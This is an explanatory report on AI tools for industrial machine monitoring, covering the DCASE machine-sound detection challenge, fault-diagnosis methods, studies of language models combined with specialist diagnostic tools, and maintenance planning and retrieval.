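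A network can also learn normal sound by learning to tell several similar machines apart. If it then fails to recognise pump 3 from its sound, pump 3 may have a fault. Koizumi, Kawaguchi and colleagues (2020) report in *Description and Discussion on DCASE2020 Challenge Task2* that several leading teams in a competition developed this idea independently. They suggest that it did poorly on toy conveyors for some teams because the network mixes up healthy machines that sound alike and raises false alarms.

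### The DCASE machine-sound task

That competition is part of DCASE (Detection and Classification of Acoustic Scenes and Events), a yearly research challenge. Researchers at Hitachi, NTT and several other organisations have run its machine-sound task since 2020. The first edition used two public datasets, ToyADMOS for toy machines and MIMII for valves, pumps, fans and slide rails. Teams received about 1,000 clips of each machine running normally, each clip around ten seconds long. The organisers made the faulty sounds by deliberately damaging machines, and mixed all the recordings with noise from real factories.

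Later editions added difficulties that a plant owner would also face:

| Year | New condition |
|---|---|
| 2020 | Training on normal sounds only |
| 2021 | Speed, load or noise changes between training and testing, and the detector knows which condition applies |
| 2022 | The detector no longer knows which condition applies |
| 2023 | "First-shot": a new type of machine, with data from only one example |
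| 2024 | Operating conditions hidden for several machines |
| 2025 | Extra recordings of the machine alone or the noise alone |
| 2026 | Two microphones, one near the machine and one farther away |

The change in conditions between training and testing is called a domain shift. Since 2023, teams have had 990 normal clips from the familiar condition and only ten from the new one. At ten seconds a clip, that is almost three hours of sound compared with less than two minutes.

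First-shot means that a team cannot adjust its detector by trying it on known faults in the same type of machine. A plant owner who installs a tool on a new compressor is in the same position. Dohi, Imoto and colleagues (2023) point out in *Description and Discussion on DCASE 2023 Challenge Task 2* that the owner may have just one such machine and no recordings of its faults.

DCASE's main measure is the area under the curve (AUC), which Ammar Khodja and colleagues also used. It measures how often a faulty clip scores higher than a normal one. A second measure, the partial AUC, covers only thresholds that flag at most 10% of normal clips. Koizumi and colleagues included it because people stop trusting a detector that often gives false alarms.

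The official score is the harmonic mean of these results, which gives extra weight to poor ones. If a detector scores 90% on one machine and 45% on another, the ordinary average is 67.5% but the harmonic mean is 60%. This suits a plant owner who needs a tool that works on every machine it monitors.

### How well the detectors did

In 2020, the organisers' simple autoencoder had AUCs from 54% to 96% on the individual machines in the development data, and most of the 40 teams beat it. The first-shot rules made the task harder. In 2022, 22 of 31 teams beat the organisers' detectors. In 2023, only 11 of 23 beat the simpler of the organisers' two detectors, and eight beat the stronger one.

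Detectors coped better with a new type of machine than with a new operating condition. Dohi and colleagues found that, under a familiar condition, about half of the 20 leading teams did better on new machine types than on the types they had used to develop their detectors. Under the changed condition, most did worse.

For a fan, the simple autoencoder's AUC was 80% in the familiar condition and 36% in the new one. In 64% of comparisons, a healthy fan in the new condition scored as more abnormal than a damaged fan. Adjusting the score for the usual pattern of rebuilding errors raised the AUC to 87% in the familiar condition and 46% in the new one, which is still worse than chance.

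DCASE (2025) reports an official score of 61.63% for the winner of that year's task and 56.51% for the organisers' best detector. The winner's AUC ranged from 90% on a screw feeder to 44% on a toy remote-controlled car.

The 2026 winner, a team from Mitsubishi Electric Research Laboratories, scored 70.24% (DCASE, 2026). The next team scored about 65.5%, and the organisers' autoencoder scored 59.80%. Almost half of the teams, including Huang and colleagues, scored below the autoencoder. The machines change every year, so the rise from 61.63% to 70.24% does not directly measure progress. However, the winner's lead over the organisers' detector doubled, from about 5 points to 10.

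The second microphone probably contributed to that lead. In *The MERL Systems for DCASE 2026 Challenge Task 2*, Fujimura, Wichern and colleagues (2026) describe a system that uses one microphone to capture the noise. They simulated noisy two-microphone recordings from other sound collections and trained a model to recover the features of the clean sound. The system then looks for faults in the recovered features. The organisers' autoencoder used only the near microphone.

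Even the best overall system can be a poor choice for a particular machine. On the fan in the 2026 development data, the winner's AUC was 58%, while a team ranked 140th reached 92%. Teams had the correct answers for that fan, so the 92% may partly reflect tuning. A plant owner should still ask for results on similar machines rather than an overall score.

### What the scores mean in a noisy plant

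An AUC does not depend on a particular threshold, so it gives no false-alarm rate. A plant has to set a threshold, usually without any recordings of faults to guide the choice. In a 2026 competition, three teams chose thresholds that flagged every test clip as faulty, although two of them ranked well above the organisers' autoencoder. *Robust Train-Normal Calibration for First-Shot Machine Sound Anomaly Detection* (Zhang and Li, 2026) argues that unstable scores on normal sounds are a bigger problem than weak models. Zhang and Li's own entry made the opposite error and flagged almost nothing.

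DCASE also publishes each team's recall (the share of faulty clips that it flagged) and precision (the share of flagged clips that were faulty). For a sander, the winner's recall was about 46% and its precision about 71%. Half of the test clips were faulty, so the detector must have flagged roughly 19 of every 100 healthy clips. For a machine that combines a blower and a dust collector, recall was 100%, but the detector also flagged about 65 of every 100 healthy clips.

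In a plant, nearly all clips come from healthy machines. If a tool recorded the sander every ten minutes, a 19% false-alarm rate would mean 27 false alarms a day. If one clip in 1,000 came from a faulty machine, only about one alarm in 400 would be correct.

Low recall matters less for a lasting fault, such as a damaged bearing, because a tool that misses it in half of the clips has many more chances to detect it. But waiting for several suspicious clips in a row would do little to prevent false alarms from a neighbouring compressor that runs for an hour, because its noise would affect every clip in that hour.

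The DCASE results come from a laboratory, where the organisers played factory noise through loudspeakers in the four corners of the recording room, according to DCASE's *Noise-aware Unsupervised Anomalous Sound Detection for Machine Condition Monitoring* (2026). The machines in the final 2026 test were a toy drone, a toothbrush, a sewing machine, a sander and the blower. The scores can help a plant owner compare methods for handling noise and changed conditions, but they don't show how many failing pumps a tool would find in a refinery. For that, the owner needs field records that give the number of machines and months monitored, the faults maintenance staff confirmed, the faults the tool missed and the false alarms per machine.

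An inspection robot can carry a microphone from machine to machine, which saves installing one at each, but it records each machine only briefly. Suppose it visits a pump every four hours and records for ten seconds, or one minute a day in total. If an intermittent fault is audible 5% of the time and the visits fall at random, the robot has only about a one-in-four chance of recording it on a given day. The robot is therefore much better suited to detecting a lasting leak than an occasional knock.

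### Placement, changing conditions and silent faults

A second microphone helps show where a sound probably came from. A bang that is louder at the microphone farther from the machine being monitored probably came from another machine. The 2025 version of the task instead provided recordings of the background noise alone, but a plant has to stop the machine to make these, which a refinery can seldom do.

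Microphones also have to stay in place. Nishida and colleagues list microphone arrangement among the causes of domain shift, along with speed, load and temperature. If a maintenance worker moves a microphone while repairing a pump, the detector may treat the pump's healthy sound as abnormal. The plant owner should then record new clips of the pump running normally before relying on the detector again.

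Changes in speed and load cause similar false alarms. *An Outlier Exposed Anomalous Sound Detection System for Domain Generalization* (Wilkinghoff, 2022) notes that detectors often flag normal sounds after a change in a machine's settings or surroundings. This problem is harder in DCASE than it needs to be in a plant, because DCASE detectors must use a single threshold without knowing which condition applies. In a plant, a distributed control system often records a machine's speed and load. The owner can pass these readings to the tool and collect clips of normal sound for each common setting.

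The software can recalculate a bearing's fault frequency whenever the speed changes. If the speed varies within a single recording, the software can convert the signal from readings per second to readings per turn of the shaft. The strikes on the outer race then come 3.585 times per turn at any speed.

Bearing faults are still hard to detect on slow shafts. If the same shaft turned only 30 times a minute, the balls would strike the pit less than twice a second and much more gently. Severe damage can also be misleading, because as pits spread around the race, the separate strikes merge into continuous noise and the peak in the envelope spectrum may shrink. The tool should therefore monitor the overall vibration level as well, since a smaller peak doesn't prove that the bearing has improved.

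Other faults make no unusual sound. A damaged standby pump is silent until somebody starts it. The wrongly calibrated level gauge at Toledo made no noise, and neither would the cooling-water valve stuck at 40% open. Process measurements can reveal the gauge and valve faults.

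## Finding the cause of a detected fault

A detector's alarm means that some readings are unusual. Diagnosis works back from those readings to a cause, but the same readings often fit several causes.

### Why symptoms rarely point to one cause

A single fault produces many symptoms because flows, heat and control signals carry its effects around the plant. In the simulated Tennessee Eastman process, Fault 7 is a loss of pressure in one feed line. *FaultExplainer* (Khan, Nahar and colleagues, 2024) lists six readings that this fault disturbed. The feed flow fell by 8.9%, although the control system had raised its signal to the feed valve by 13.1%. Pressures in the reactor, separator and stripper fell by 3.0–3.7%, and the compressor did 3.6% less work. An operator could see alarms from all four of these units, though none of them is faulty.

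Different causes can also produce the same symptoms. A reactor may lose cooling because the water arrives too warm or because the water valve sticks, and either fault changes the readings around the cooling loop. At Toledo, the high level in the mix drum was consistent with either treating solution or naphtha.

The order of events helps identify the cause of a fault, because a cause comes before its effects. But readings don't always arrive in the order the events happened. A laboratory analysis that shows a bad feed may reach the control room long after the feed has changed the temperature.

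### Contribution plots

A contribution plot is a bar chart showing how much each sensor adds to the squared prediction error (SPE) or T² in principal component analysis (PCA). These plots are popular because they are easy to set up and need no prior knowledge of the plant, according to *Large Multistream Data Analytics for Monitoring and Diagnostics in Manufacturing Systems* (2018).

In a bar chart of each sensor's contribution to an alarm, the tallest bar can belong to a sensor that is working correctly. Suppose a main pipe splits into branches A and B, and each of the three pipes has a flow meter. The flow averages 100 tonnes an hour in the main pipe and 50 in each branch. The branch flows vary independently, each with a standard deviation of 4 tonnes an hour. One day, 46 tonnes an hour flow into branch A and 54 into branch B, but branch A's meter has developed an error and reads 8 too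 high. The meters show 100 for the main pipe and 54 for each branch. None of these readings is unusual by itself, but the branch readings add up to 108, which is 8 more than the main pipe's reading.

On the common scale that PCA uses, the readings are 0 for the main pipe and +1 for each branch. The part of each reading that the normal pattern cannot reproduce is about −0.71 for the main pipe and +0.5 for each branch. Squaring these values gives contributions of 0.5, 0.25 and 0.25 to the squared prediction error (SPE). The main meter is correct but accounts for half of the SPE, and the faulty meter contributes no more than the healthy meter on branch B.

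Engineers call this spread of one sensor's error to the others "smearing". It happens because PCA rebuilds each reading partly from the others, so an error in one meter distorts the rebuilt values for all three.

Reconstruction-based contributions reduce the problem. For each sensor, the software calculates how much the SPE would fall if it replaced only that reading with the value that best fits the others. *PCA Methods and Evidence Based Filtering for Robust Aircraft Sensor Fault Diagnosis* (2022) explains that if only one sensor is wrong, this method never ranks a healthy sensor above it, while ordinary contributions do not guarantee this. In the pipe example, changing any one of the three readings can remove the whole error, so the meters correctly tie, because one flow balance cannot show which meter is wrong.

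Even without smearing, a contribution plot shows only which sensors are involved, not what caused the fault. If the cooling-water valve sticks, the tallest bars may belong to the water flow and the reactor temperature, although both readings are correct.

### Cause-and-effect rules and physical residuals

In a cause-and-effect diagram, engineers draw an arrow from each variable to the ones it affects and mark whether a rise in the first raises or lowers the second. For example, opening the cooling-water valve raises the water flow, which lowers the reactor temperature. If the temperature is high and the flow is low, software can follow the arrows back to the valve, the pipe or the water supply. However, the control loop adds an arrow from the temperature back to the valve, so the search can go in a circle.

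Residuals from physical equations can narrow the search further. Each equation involves only some of the sensors and equipment, so each fault disturbs a particular set of residuals, known as its signature. For the branching pipe, an engineer could compare the main flow with the sum of the branches, each branch flow with its valve's position, and the main flow with the pump's speed.

| Fault | Main flow and branches disagree | Branch A and its valve disagree | Branch B and its valve disagree | Main flow and pump disagree |
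|---|---|---|---|---|
| Branch A meter wrong | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Branch B meter wrong | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Main meter wrong | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| Valve A stuck | No | Yes | No | No |
| Leak between the meters | Yes | No | No | No |

Suppose valve A's position implies a flow of 46 tonnes an hour, but branch A's meter reads 54. The difference, or residual, is 8. The branch readings also add up to 8 more than the main flow, and the other two residuals are zero. Only a faulty meter on branch A matches this pattern. The signature identifies the faulty sensor, which the contribution plot could not do, but it required three more equations from an engineer.

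PRO-AID, a diagnostic program from Argonne National Laboratory in the United States, uses the same approach with equations for the conservation of mass, momentum and energy. *Integrating LLMs for Explainable Fault Diagnosis in Complex Systems* (Dave, Nguyen and Vilim, 2024) describes a test on equipment that purifies liquid sodium. Operators added 10°C to the output of one thermocouple (a temperature sensor) on a heat exchanger. About a minute later, five residuals moved away from zero. The delay came from a statistical test that prevents noise from triggering them.

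The five equations whose residuals deviated from zero all used the faulty thermocouple and the same flow meter. PRO-AID replaced each of the other three thermocouples with a calculated temperature in one of the five, so a fault in any one of them could not explain all five deviations. That left the faulty thermocouple and the flow meter as possible causes. A sixth residual stayed near zero, presumably because its equation replaced the faulty thermocouple but still used the flow meter. PRO-AID correctly named the thermocouple. The test covered only one sensor fault, though, and a plant owner would have to build and calibrate such equations for each unit.

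### Probabilities and trained classifiers

Signatures work less well for small faults, because noise can hide a residual. If the check on valve A doesn't detect the error of 8 tonnes an hour, the only remaining disagreement is between the main flow and the branches, which matches a leak in the table. But a leak would make the branches read less than the main pipe, and here they read more. Someone using a rule that ignores the sign of the residual would look for a leak that doesn't exist.

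A probabilistic network, or Bayesian network, allows for missed and false symptoms. It stores how likely each cause is and how often each cause produces each symptom. Suppose one of the three meters is wrong, and maintenance records put the probability at 40% for each branch meter and 20% for the main meter. Suppose also that each valve or pump check catches an error of this size 80% of the time and gives a false alarm 5% of the time. If only the check on valve A registers a disagreement, the probability that branch A's meter is wrong rises from 40% to 98%. If no check registers one, the probabilities stay at 40%, 40% and 20%, and the operator knows that the cause is still undetermined.

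The result depends on those input figures, and few plants have enough recorded faults to estimate them well. A standard Bayesian network also can't represent the circular influences that control loops and recycle streams create.

A classifier is a specialist model, meaning one trained for a single diagnostic task. It learns to link readings to causes from labelled examples of each fault. It needs no equations, but it can only identify faults that appear in its training data. If a strainer blocks in a plant that has never recorded that fault, the classifier may report a stuck valve instead, possibly with high confidence.

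### What a language model adds

A large language model (LLM), a general model trained on text, can combine evidence that a specialist model does not use, such as alarm messages, manuals and technicians' notes.

At CERN, the particle physics laboratory near Geneva, operators often trace a problem by hand through a hierarchy of linked devices and signals. *AI-Enhanced Operator Assistance for UNICOS Applications* (Tam, 2025) describes an LLM assistant built there that requests the status codes for a device and its neighbours, looks them up in the documentation and suggests a cause. In one demonstration, it found a code meaning that a counter had stopped updating and suggested a communication problem. Tam reports no accuracy figures, so the demonstration shows only that the lookup can work.

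An LLM can also explain a diagnosis that other software has made. Dave and colleagues gave GPT-4 access to PRO-AID's record of which faults disturb which residuals. They asked why PRO-AID had ruled out the other faults, and GPT-4 correctly answered that those would have disturbed a different set of residuals. However, it listed those faults as 1 to 4 and 7 to 9, omitting Fault 5.

In FaultExplainer, the LLM does more of the diagnosis. PCA first detects a fault on the Tennessee Eastman process. The software then picks the six variables with the largest contributions and sends the LLM their percentage changes and a description of the plant. The LLM proposes three causes and explains how each could have produced the changes.

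Khan and colleagues tested two OpenAI models from 2024 on 15 faults, of which PCA detected 11. When the LLMs were given a list of the 15 possible causes, GPT-4o included a correct one among its three answers for seven of the 11 faults, and o1-preview did so for nine. An answer also counted as correct if it named a fault that could not be distinguished from the true one using the six variables. Under these rules, three random guesses from the list would be right for about four of the 11 faults. GPT-4o's first answer was correct for four faults, and o1-preview's was correct for five. GPT-4o also listed the loss of one particular feed among its three causes for all 11 faults, so its correct answer on that fault is weak evidence of sound reasoning.

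Without the list of causes, each LLM named a correct or related cause for eight of the 11 faults, although the researchers had some discretion over what counted as "related". Being able to diagnose without a list is useful for faults that nobody has seen before.

The contribution step caused some of the errors. For Fault 10, a varying feed temperature, none of the six variables was directly connected to the cause, and both LLMs gave incorrect explanations based on the readings they had.

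### Letting the language model call specialist tools

In *A Large Language Model Enhanced Fault Diagnosis Framework for Chemical Processes*, Liang and Sin (2026) leave the diagnosis to specialist models, which the LLM calls through the Model Context Protocol, a standard way of connecting LLMs to other software. The LLM first runs a single neural network and reports its top fault if the network gives that fault a probability of at least 95%. Otherwise, the LLM runs a group of similar networks and also reports the main alternatives. On difficult faults, the single network was right 68.04% of the time and the group 73.67%.

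Liang and Sin tested ten LLMs on 100 Tennessee Eastman samples, half of them chosen because the diagnosis was uncertain. A response scored one point for naming the true fault first and half a point for listing it as an alternative. The best average score was about 0.83, even among LLMs that always called the right tool, so the best LLM named the true fault first in roughly 66% to 83% of cases. They conclude that the specialist models limited the scores, because the LLMs had no other evidence about the samples.

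A second LLM graded the reports for clarity and usefulness. One report named Fault 15 with a probability of about 30%, followed by Fault 21 at 29% and Fault 9 at 12%. The true fault was one of the alternatives, so the report earned half a point for accuracy, but it received the full five points for quality. Though it stated its uncertainty clearly, it advised the operator to check for symptoms of Faults 15 and 21 without naming any reading or valve to check.

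Open LLMs, which a plant owner can run on its own computers, generally did worse than commercial ones. This is a problem for the many plants that cannot use a cloud service because they keep their control networks off the internet. The models tested were already old by late 2026, so a buyer should repeat the comparison with current ones.

### When the language model and the specialist disagree

An LLM that sees both the plant readings and a specialist tool's diagnosis could in principle outperform the tool by correcting its errors. *When LLMs Sit Above Diagnostic Tools* (Kim, 2026), an October preprint, tests whether it does. The main experiment used seven LLMs and 150 simulated Tennessee Eastman runs, 25 normal and 25 with each of five faults. The specialist tool was a logistic regression, a simple statistical classifier, trained on 300 other runs.

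Each LLM diagnosed each run three times. In the first call, it received a numerical summary of all 52 variables and chose from the six possible answers. The second call repeated the same request to measure how often the answer changes without any new information. The third call added one sentence with the specialist's diagnosis.

| Method | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| LLMs alone | 64.67% |
| LLMs with the specialist's diagnosis | 77.43% |
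| Specialist alone | 83.33% |
| Ideal selector | 92.76% |

The ideal selector is a calculation that counts a case as correct if either the LLM or the specialist was right. The specialist's advice improved the LLMs by 12.8 percentage points (95% confidence interval 9.7 to 15.9). But adding an average LLM from this group to the specialist would have reduced accuracy by 5.9 points (interval 0.7 to 12.0).

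The 1,050 combinations of LLM and run show where the loss came from:

| Right before combining | Cases | Final answer wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Both | 580 | 9 |
| Specialist only | 295 | 140 |
| LLM only | 99 | 15 |
| Neither | 76 | 73 |

The LLMs failed to use 140 of the specialist's 295 corrections. When the specialist's advice was wrong, they gave up only 15 of 99 correct answers, and in 14 of these cases they copied the specialist's label. They never switched to that label in the repeat calls without advice, so chance variation does not explain the copying.

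The averages hide large differences between the LLMs:

| LLM | Accuracy alone | Accuracy with advice | Specialist's corrections used | Own correct answers kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 52.7% | 84.0% | 56 of 58 | 3 of 12 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 83.3% | 83.3% | 0 of 15 | 15 of 15 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 76.7% | 82.0% | 9 of 25 | 15 of 15 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 60.7% | 78.0% | 29 of 46 | 8 of 12 |
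| Kimi K3 | 62.7% | 74.7% | 22 of 46 | 13 of 15 |
| GLM-5.3 | 54.7% | 72.0% | 30 of 58 | 15 of 15 |
| Qwen 3.8 | 62.0% | 68.0% | 9 of 47 | 15 of 15 |

Claude Sonnet 5 was the least accurate LLM on its own but became the most accurate when given the specialist's advice, because it nearly always adopted the specialist's answer. Claude Opus 5.5 was as accurate as the specialist but never used any of the specialist's corrections. Neither model was good at judging which source to trust in a particular case.

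The ranking also depends on the share of runs that are normal. The specialist reported a fault in 14 of the 25 normal runs, or 56%. The LLMs did so in 4.6% of normal cases without advice and 9.7% with it. On faulty runs, the specialist was right 91% of the time and the LLMs with advice 75%. If more than about 26% of the runs had been normal, instead of one in six, the LLMs with advice would have had the higher overall accuracy. Plant operators would usually ask for a diagnosis only after an alarm, but if many of those alarms are false, the specialist could lose its lead.

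### Prompts, physical evidence and reasoning effort

Changing the instructions did not solve the problem. Kim told the LLMs to decide which diagnosis the evidence supported better and not to defer automatically to either source. They then gave up six correct answers instead of 15, but missed 161 corrections instead of 140, and accuracy fell to 76.1%. When the prompt also restated each LLM's earlier answer, the LLMs gave up no correct answers but missed 215 corrections, and accuracy fell to 72.2%. Replacing the original specialist with a random forest that had 84.0% accuracy produced almost the same gap.

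Better physical evidence made the LLMs less likely to follow wrong advice about bearings. In one version of this test, they received only a general summary of the vibration. In the other, they also received the signal strength at each calculated fault frequency and a note on which part of the bearing that frequency indicates. The prompt then included a claim that an engineer suspected a different fault. Among recordings that an LLM had diagnosed correctly with both kinds of evidence, the wrong advice changed 34% of answers when the LLM had only the summary and 9.5% when it also had the fault frequencies, after allowing for changes in the repeat calls.

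On another set of bearings, which ran until they failed, the added evidence cut the share of faulty recordings that the LLMs called healthy from 48.3% to 0.6%, but raised the share of healthy recordings that they called faulty from 26.1% to 87.5%. On the Tennessee Eastman process, merely grouping the same measurements by plant section gave no clear benefit.

Longer reasoning improved the LLMs' own diagnoses but did not clearly improve their use of advice. When four of the LLMs were set to reason for longer, their accuracy without advice rose by 5.2 points. Their accuracy with advice rose by 2.2 points, an increase small enough to be due to chance.

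The main experiment has several limits. Kim chose a specialist that erred and disagreed with the LLMs often enough to make the test informative, so the 92.76% for an ideal selector doesn't predict what another plant could gain. The prompt described the specialist's diagnosis as "not itself physical evidence", which may have led the LLMs to discount it. The data came from a simulation with only five kinds of fault. The study has one author, and the code is not yet public, so other researchers can't easily check it.

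The other datasets give weaker support. In 22 comparisons on bearings, the LLM with advice was clearly worse than the better single source in three and clearly better in one, with no clear difference in the other 18. On data from a real semiconductor etching machine, wrong advice led the LLM to abandon six of 23 correct answers, but that test included no trained specialist for comparison.

Plant owners can act on the result without waiting for a replication. Before paying to add an LLM to a specialist model, they should ask for the model's accuracy with and without the LLM on the same cases, including separate counts of false alarms and missed faults.

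### Whether a fluent explanation is evidence

An operator usually sees the LLM's diagnosis with a paragraph of reasoning. Khan and colleagues print four of o1-preview's explanations in full. Each explanation attributes all six changes in the readings to the proposed cause, but two of the four diagnoses were wrong.

One of the wrong explanations was for Fault 10, in which the feed temperature varies. According to o1-preview, the reaction had slowed, so the control system added more of one reactant and more steam to remove what had not reacted. Each step is chemically reasonable, and an operator reading the explanation would have found no obvious mistake.

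A fluent explanation is evidence that a diagnosis is right only to the extent that right diagnoses come with fluent explanations more often than wrong ones do. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a tool is right 65% of the time and writes a fluent explanation for 95% of its right diagnoses and 90% of its wrong ones. A fluent explanation then raises the probability that the diagnosis is right from 65% to only 66%.

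An explanation can also misrepresent how the tool reached its answer. Researchers call an explanation faithful if it describes the actual basis of the decision, whether or not the decision was right. With PRO-AID, an engineer can check the LLM's account against the stored signatures. FaultExplainer has no such record of how the LLM chose a cause. An engineer could test an explanation by changing a reading it relies on and running the diagnosis again. If the answer stays the same, the reading probably mattered less than the explanation implied.

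Software can estimate how much each sensor influenced a trained classifier's result. Gravanis, Kyriakou and colleagues (2026), in *Explainability for Fault Detection System in Chemical Processes*, applied two such methods, SHAP and Integrated Gradients, to the same Tennessee Eastman classifier. The methods mostly identified the same sensors, but in some cases those identified by SHAP seemed closer to the root cause. That makes SHAP more helpful for finding the fault, but it doesn't prove that SHAP describes more faithfully how the classifier reached its result. A classifier can reach the right answer by using data from an irrelevant sensor, and a faithful explanation would then point to that sensor.

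An explanation is more useful when it predicts something the operator can check. A gradually slowing reaction should have made the readings drift steadily in one direction, whereas a randomly varying feed temperature would make them fluctuate. FaultExplainer gave the LLM only the values at the last moment of the run, so a trend chart would have been new evidence. Suppose 90% of right diagnoses and 20% of wrong ones pass such a check. Passing it would raise the probability that the diagnosis is right from 65% to 89%.

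## Recommending maintenance and repairs

A diagnosis prevents a failure only if somebody acts on it. In most plants, that requires a work order, a record of which machine technicians should work on, what they should do, how soon and with which parts. AI tools can help draft work orders, but even a correct diagnosis leaves several decisions to be made.

### From an alert to a work order

Take a cooling-water pump whose vibration has a new peak at its bearing's outer-race frequency. The likely cause is a pit in the race. The maintenance planner still has to work through these steps:

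| Step | Decision for the pump | What an AI tool can draw on |
|---|---|---|
| Severity | What happens if the pump stops, and does the standby work? | Failure-mode table, equipment register |
| Time left | Can the job wait for the shutdown in six weeks? | Vibration trend, past failures |
| Inspection or repair | Check the bearing first, or replace it now? | Probability of the fault, cost of past jobs |
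| Parts | Is the right bearing in stock? | Parts list, stock records |
| Isolation | How do technicians make the pump safe to open? | Approved procedure for that pump |
| Confirmation | Did the repair remove the fault? | Readings before and after the job |

A failure-mode table lists how each component can fail, with the causes, the effects and often the usual response. The table helps in judging how severe a failure is, but engineers write it in advance, so it doesn't help with a failure that nobody listed.

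Past work orders are harder to use. Zhou and Patel (2026), in *An LLM-Agentic Framework for Intelligent Work Order Management in Industrial Maintenance*, worked with records from 11 chillers, the machines that supply cold water for cooling. The records were free text, full of jargon and sometimes incomplete, and had no failure categories. Zhou and Patel used an LLM and an international standard to draw up 137 failure and maintenance codes, then labelled the old work orders with them. Their software matches each new alert to a failure category and ranks the resulting jobs by the alerts' frequency and severity. It can also group related jobs so that technicians do them together. A weakness of ranking by frequency is that an alarm that repeatedly switches on and off could push a minor job up the list.

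Isolation means cutting the pump off from every source of energy and fluid. Technicians lock off the motor's power, close and lock the valves on both sides, drain the casing and release its pressure. They then test that the motor cannot start and that no pressure remains. An LLM can find the approved procedure, but it should not write a new one, because leaving out one valve could kill someone. It also should not rely on assumptions about what the equipment contains, as the field workers at Toledo did with the mix drum.

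After a bearing is replaced, a technician measures the vibration again at the same speed and load, and records what the old bearing looked like. If the old bearing was healthy, the record has to include that. Otherwise the database will count an unnecessary replacement as a successful repair, and the tool may recommend it again.

### Estimating the time left before failure

The remaining useful life of a machine is the time until it can no longer do its job. The simplest way to estimate it is to extend a trend until it reaches a limit. Suppose the pump's vibration has risen from 4 to 5 millimetres a second in 20 days, and the plant owner stops such pumps at 7. If the vibration keeps rising at the same rate, 0.05 a day, the pump has 40 days left.

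The planner also needs to know how uncertain that figure is. If the true rate could be from 0.04 to 0.08 a day, the pump has 25 to 50 days left. A replacement bearing that takes 30 days to arrive would come ten days early on the central estimate but five days late on the worst one, so the planner should order it now. Wear often speeds up as damage spreads, and a straight-line estimate then overstates the time left.

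Trained models learn instead from machines that ran until they failed. *Moving Generality from Model to Modeler* (Chen, Zeng and Barros, 2026) found that their published errors can be misleading, using a popular set of simulated jet engines. Papers on this dataset usually cap the remaining life of the test engines at 125 cycles before calculating the error, so an engine with 200 cycles left counts as having 125. An AI agent rebuilt four published methods under this rule, and three of them had errors of 13.7 to 18.7 cycles, close to the published ones. When the agent rebuilt the methods to predict the true remaining life, all four had errors of 31 to 37 cycles on the same engines.

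The cap hid errors on engines near failure as well as on new ones. For engines within 125 cycles of failure, whose true values the cap does not change, the methods built to predict true remaining life still had errors of 25 to 34 cycles. With an error of that size, a model could easily predict 40 cycles for an engine that has ten left.

Chen and colleagues also gave LLM agents two hours to build a predictor for each task in a collection of 24 datasets, seven of them about remaining life. They tested the predictors on machines or operating conditions the agents had not seen. On average, GPT-6 Astra removed 43% of the error of a simple baseline. Nearly one run in ten produced a predictor worse than the baseline, but the scoring counted these runs as zero. When negative scores were allowed, Astra's average fell to about 34%, behind Kimi K3 at 38%. Qwen3.6, small enough to run on a plant's own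 workstation, removed only 14% and produced no working predictor in 17 of 58 runs. A plant owner should therefore check any new estimator against a simple trend line on machines it was not trained on.

### When an inspection pays for itself

If an inspection costs $5,000 and would prevent a $200,000 failure when a fault is present, it is worth doing when the chance of a fault exceeds 5,000 ÷ 200,000, or 2.5%. At a 2% chance, 100 inspections cost $500,000 and prevent an average of $400,000 in losses from two failures. At 3%, they prevent an average of $600,000 in losses from three failures.

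This rule assumes that the inspection always finds the fault, that the fault would certainly have caused the failure, that the repair adds no cost and that the inspection does no harm. Real inspections seldom meet all these conditions. Suppose technicians find 80% of faults, only half of the faults would have caused a failure before the next planned shutdown, and a planned repair costs $20,000. Inspecting a faulty machine then saves an average of 0.8 × (0.5 × $200,000 − $20,000) = $64,000, and the threshold rises to $5,000 ÷ $64,000, or 7.8%.

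The rule also requires the actual probability that the machine has a fault given the alert, which may be very different from the confidence figure on the tool's screen. McKinsey's *Establishing the right analytics-based maintenance strategy* argues that companies put much of their effort into reducing missed breakdowns, although false alarms often make predictive maintenance less viable. The rule covers only money, so if the failure could injure someone, the decision to inspect depends on the plant's safety requirements instead.

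Opening a machine can also cause a new failure. EY's *How preventive maintenance can backfire and harm your assets* warns that technicians cannot reassemble equipment as well as the factory did, so they may introduce a new point of failure each time they take it apart. If opening the pump causes a new $200,000 failure 2% of the time, this risk adds an average cost of $4,000 for every pump opened, healthy or not. This raises the threshold in the simple rule from 2.5% to 4.5%.

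This is a good reason to inspect from outside first, for example with a second vibration reading. Suppose that check costs $5,000 and is always right, while replacing the bearing costs $30,000 and carries the same 2% risk. If the chance of a fault is 10%, the expected costs are:

| Action | Calculation | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 10% × $200,000 | $20,000 |
| Check from outside, replace only if faulty | $5,000 + 10% × ($30,000 + $4,000) | $8,400 |
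| Replace at once | $30,000 + $4,000 | $34,000 |

With these numbers, doing nothing is cheapest when the chance of a fault is below 3%, and replacing the bearing at once is cheapest above 85%. In between, the outside check is best. The 2% risk is invented, but a plant owner could estimate the real one from its records of failures soon after maintenance.

Technicians' time is limited too, so the most probable fault should not always come first. The expected loss from a 5% chance of a $200,000 failure exceeds the cost of a $5,000 inspection by $5,000, while the expected loss from a 20% chance of a $40,000 failure exceeds it by only $3,000. Extra predictions are of little use if nobody has time to act on them. Reliable Plant's *Closing Status Gap Between Maintenance and AI* describes a visit to a plant with more than 300 wireless sensors, where the visitor soon noticed a conveyor motor shaking.

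### Retrieving repair advice from documents

An LLM's training data may not include the manual for a particular pump, so most maintenance assistants use retrieval-augmented generation. The software splits manuals, procedures and past work orders into short passages. It converts each passage into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and does the same with the technician's question. It then picks the passages whose numbers are closest to the question's and gives them to the LLM, which uses them to write an answer.

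Wang and Liu (2025), in *Leveraging Generative AI for Predictive Maintenance*, built a maintenance assistant from equipment manuals, event logs and sensor data. They report better diagnostic accuracy and fewer unsupported claims. But they tested it on a simulated drone assembly line with synthetic event logs, because they could not obtain real ones.

Retrieval can still produce a wrong instruction, because a passage can closely match the question without applying to the machine being repaired. The manuals for two versions of a pump may be identical except that one gives a bolt torque of 45 newton-metres and the other 60. Both passages match the question almost equally well, so the LLM may receive the wrong one and quote it accurately. To prevent this, the software should look up the pump's model and serial number in the equipment register and search only the documents for that version.

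Obsolete procedures cause the same problem. An old procedure often uses nearly the same words as its replacement, and copies stay in shared folders for years. The search should cover only current, approved documents, and the work order should show the document number and revision so the technician can check them.

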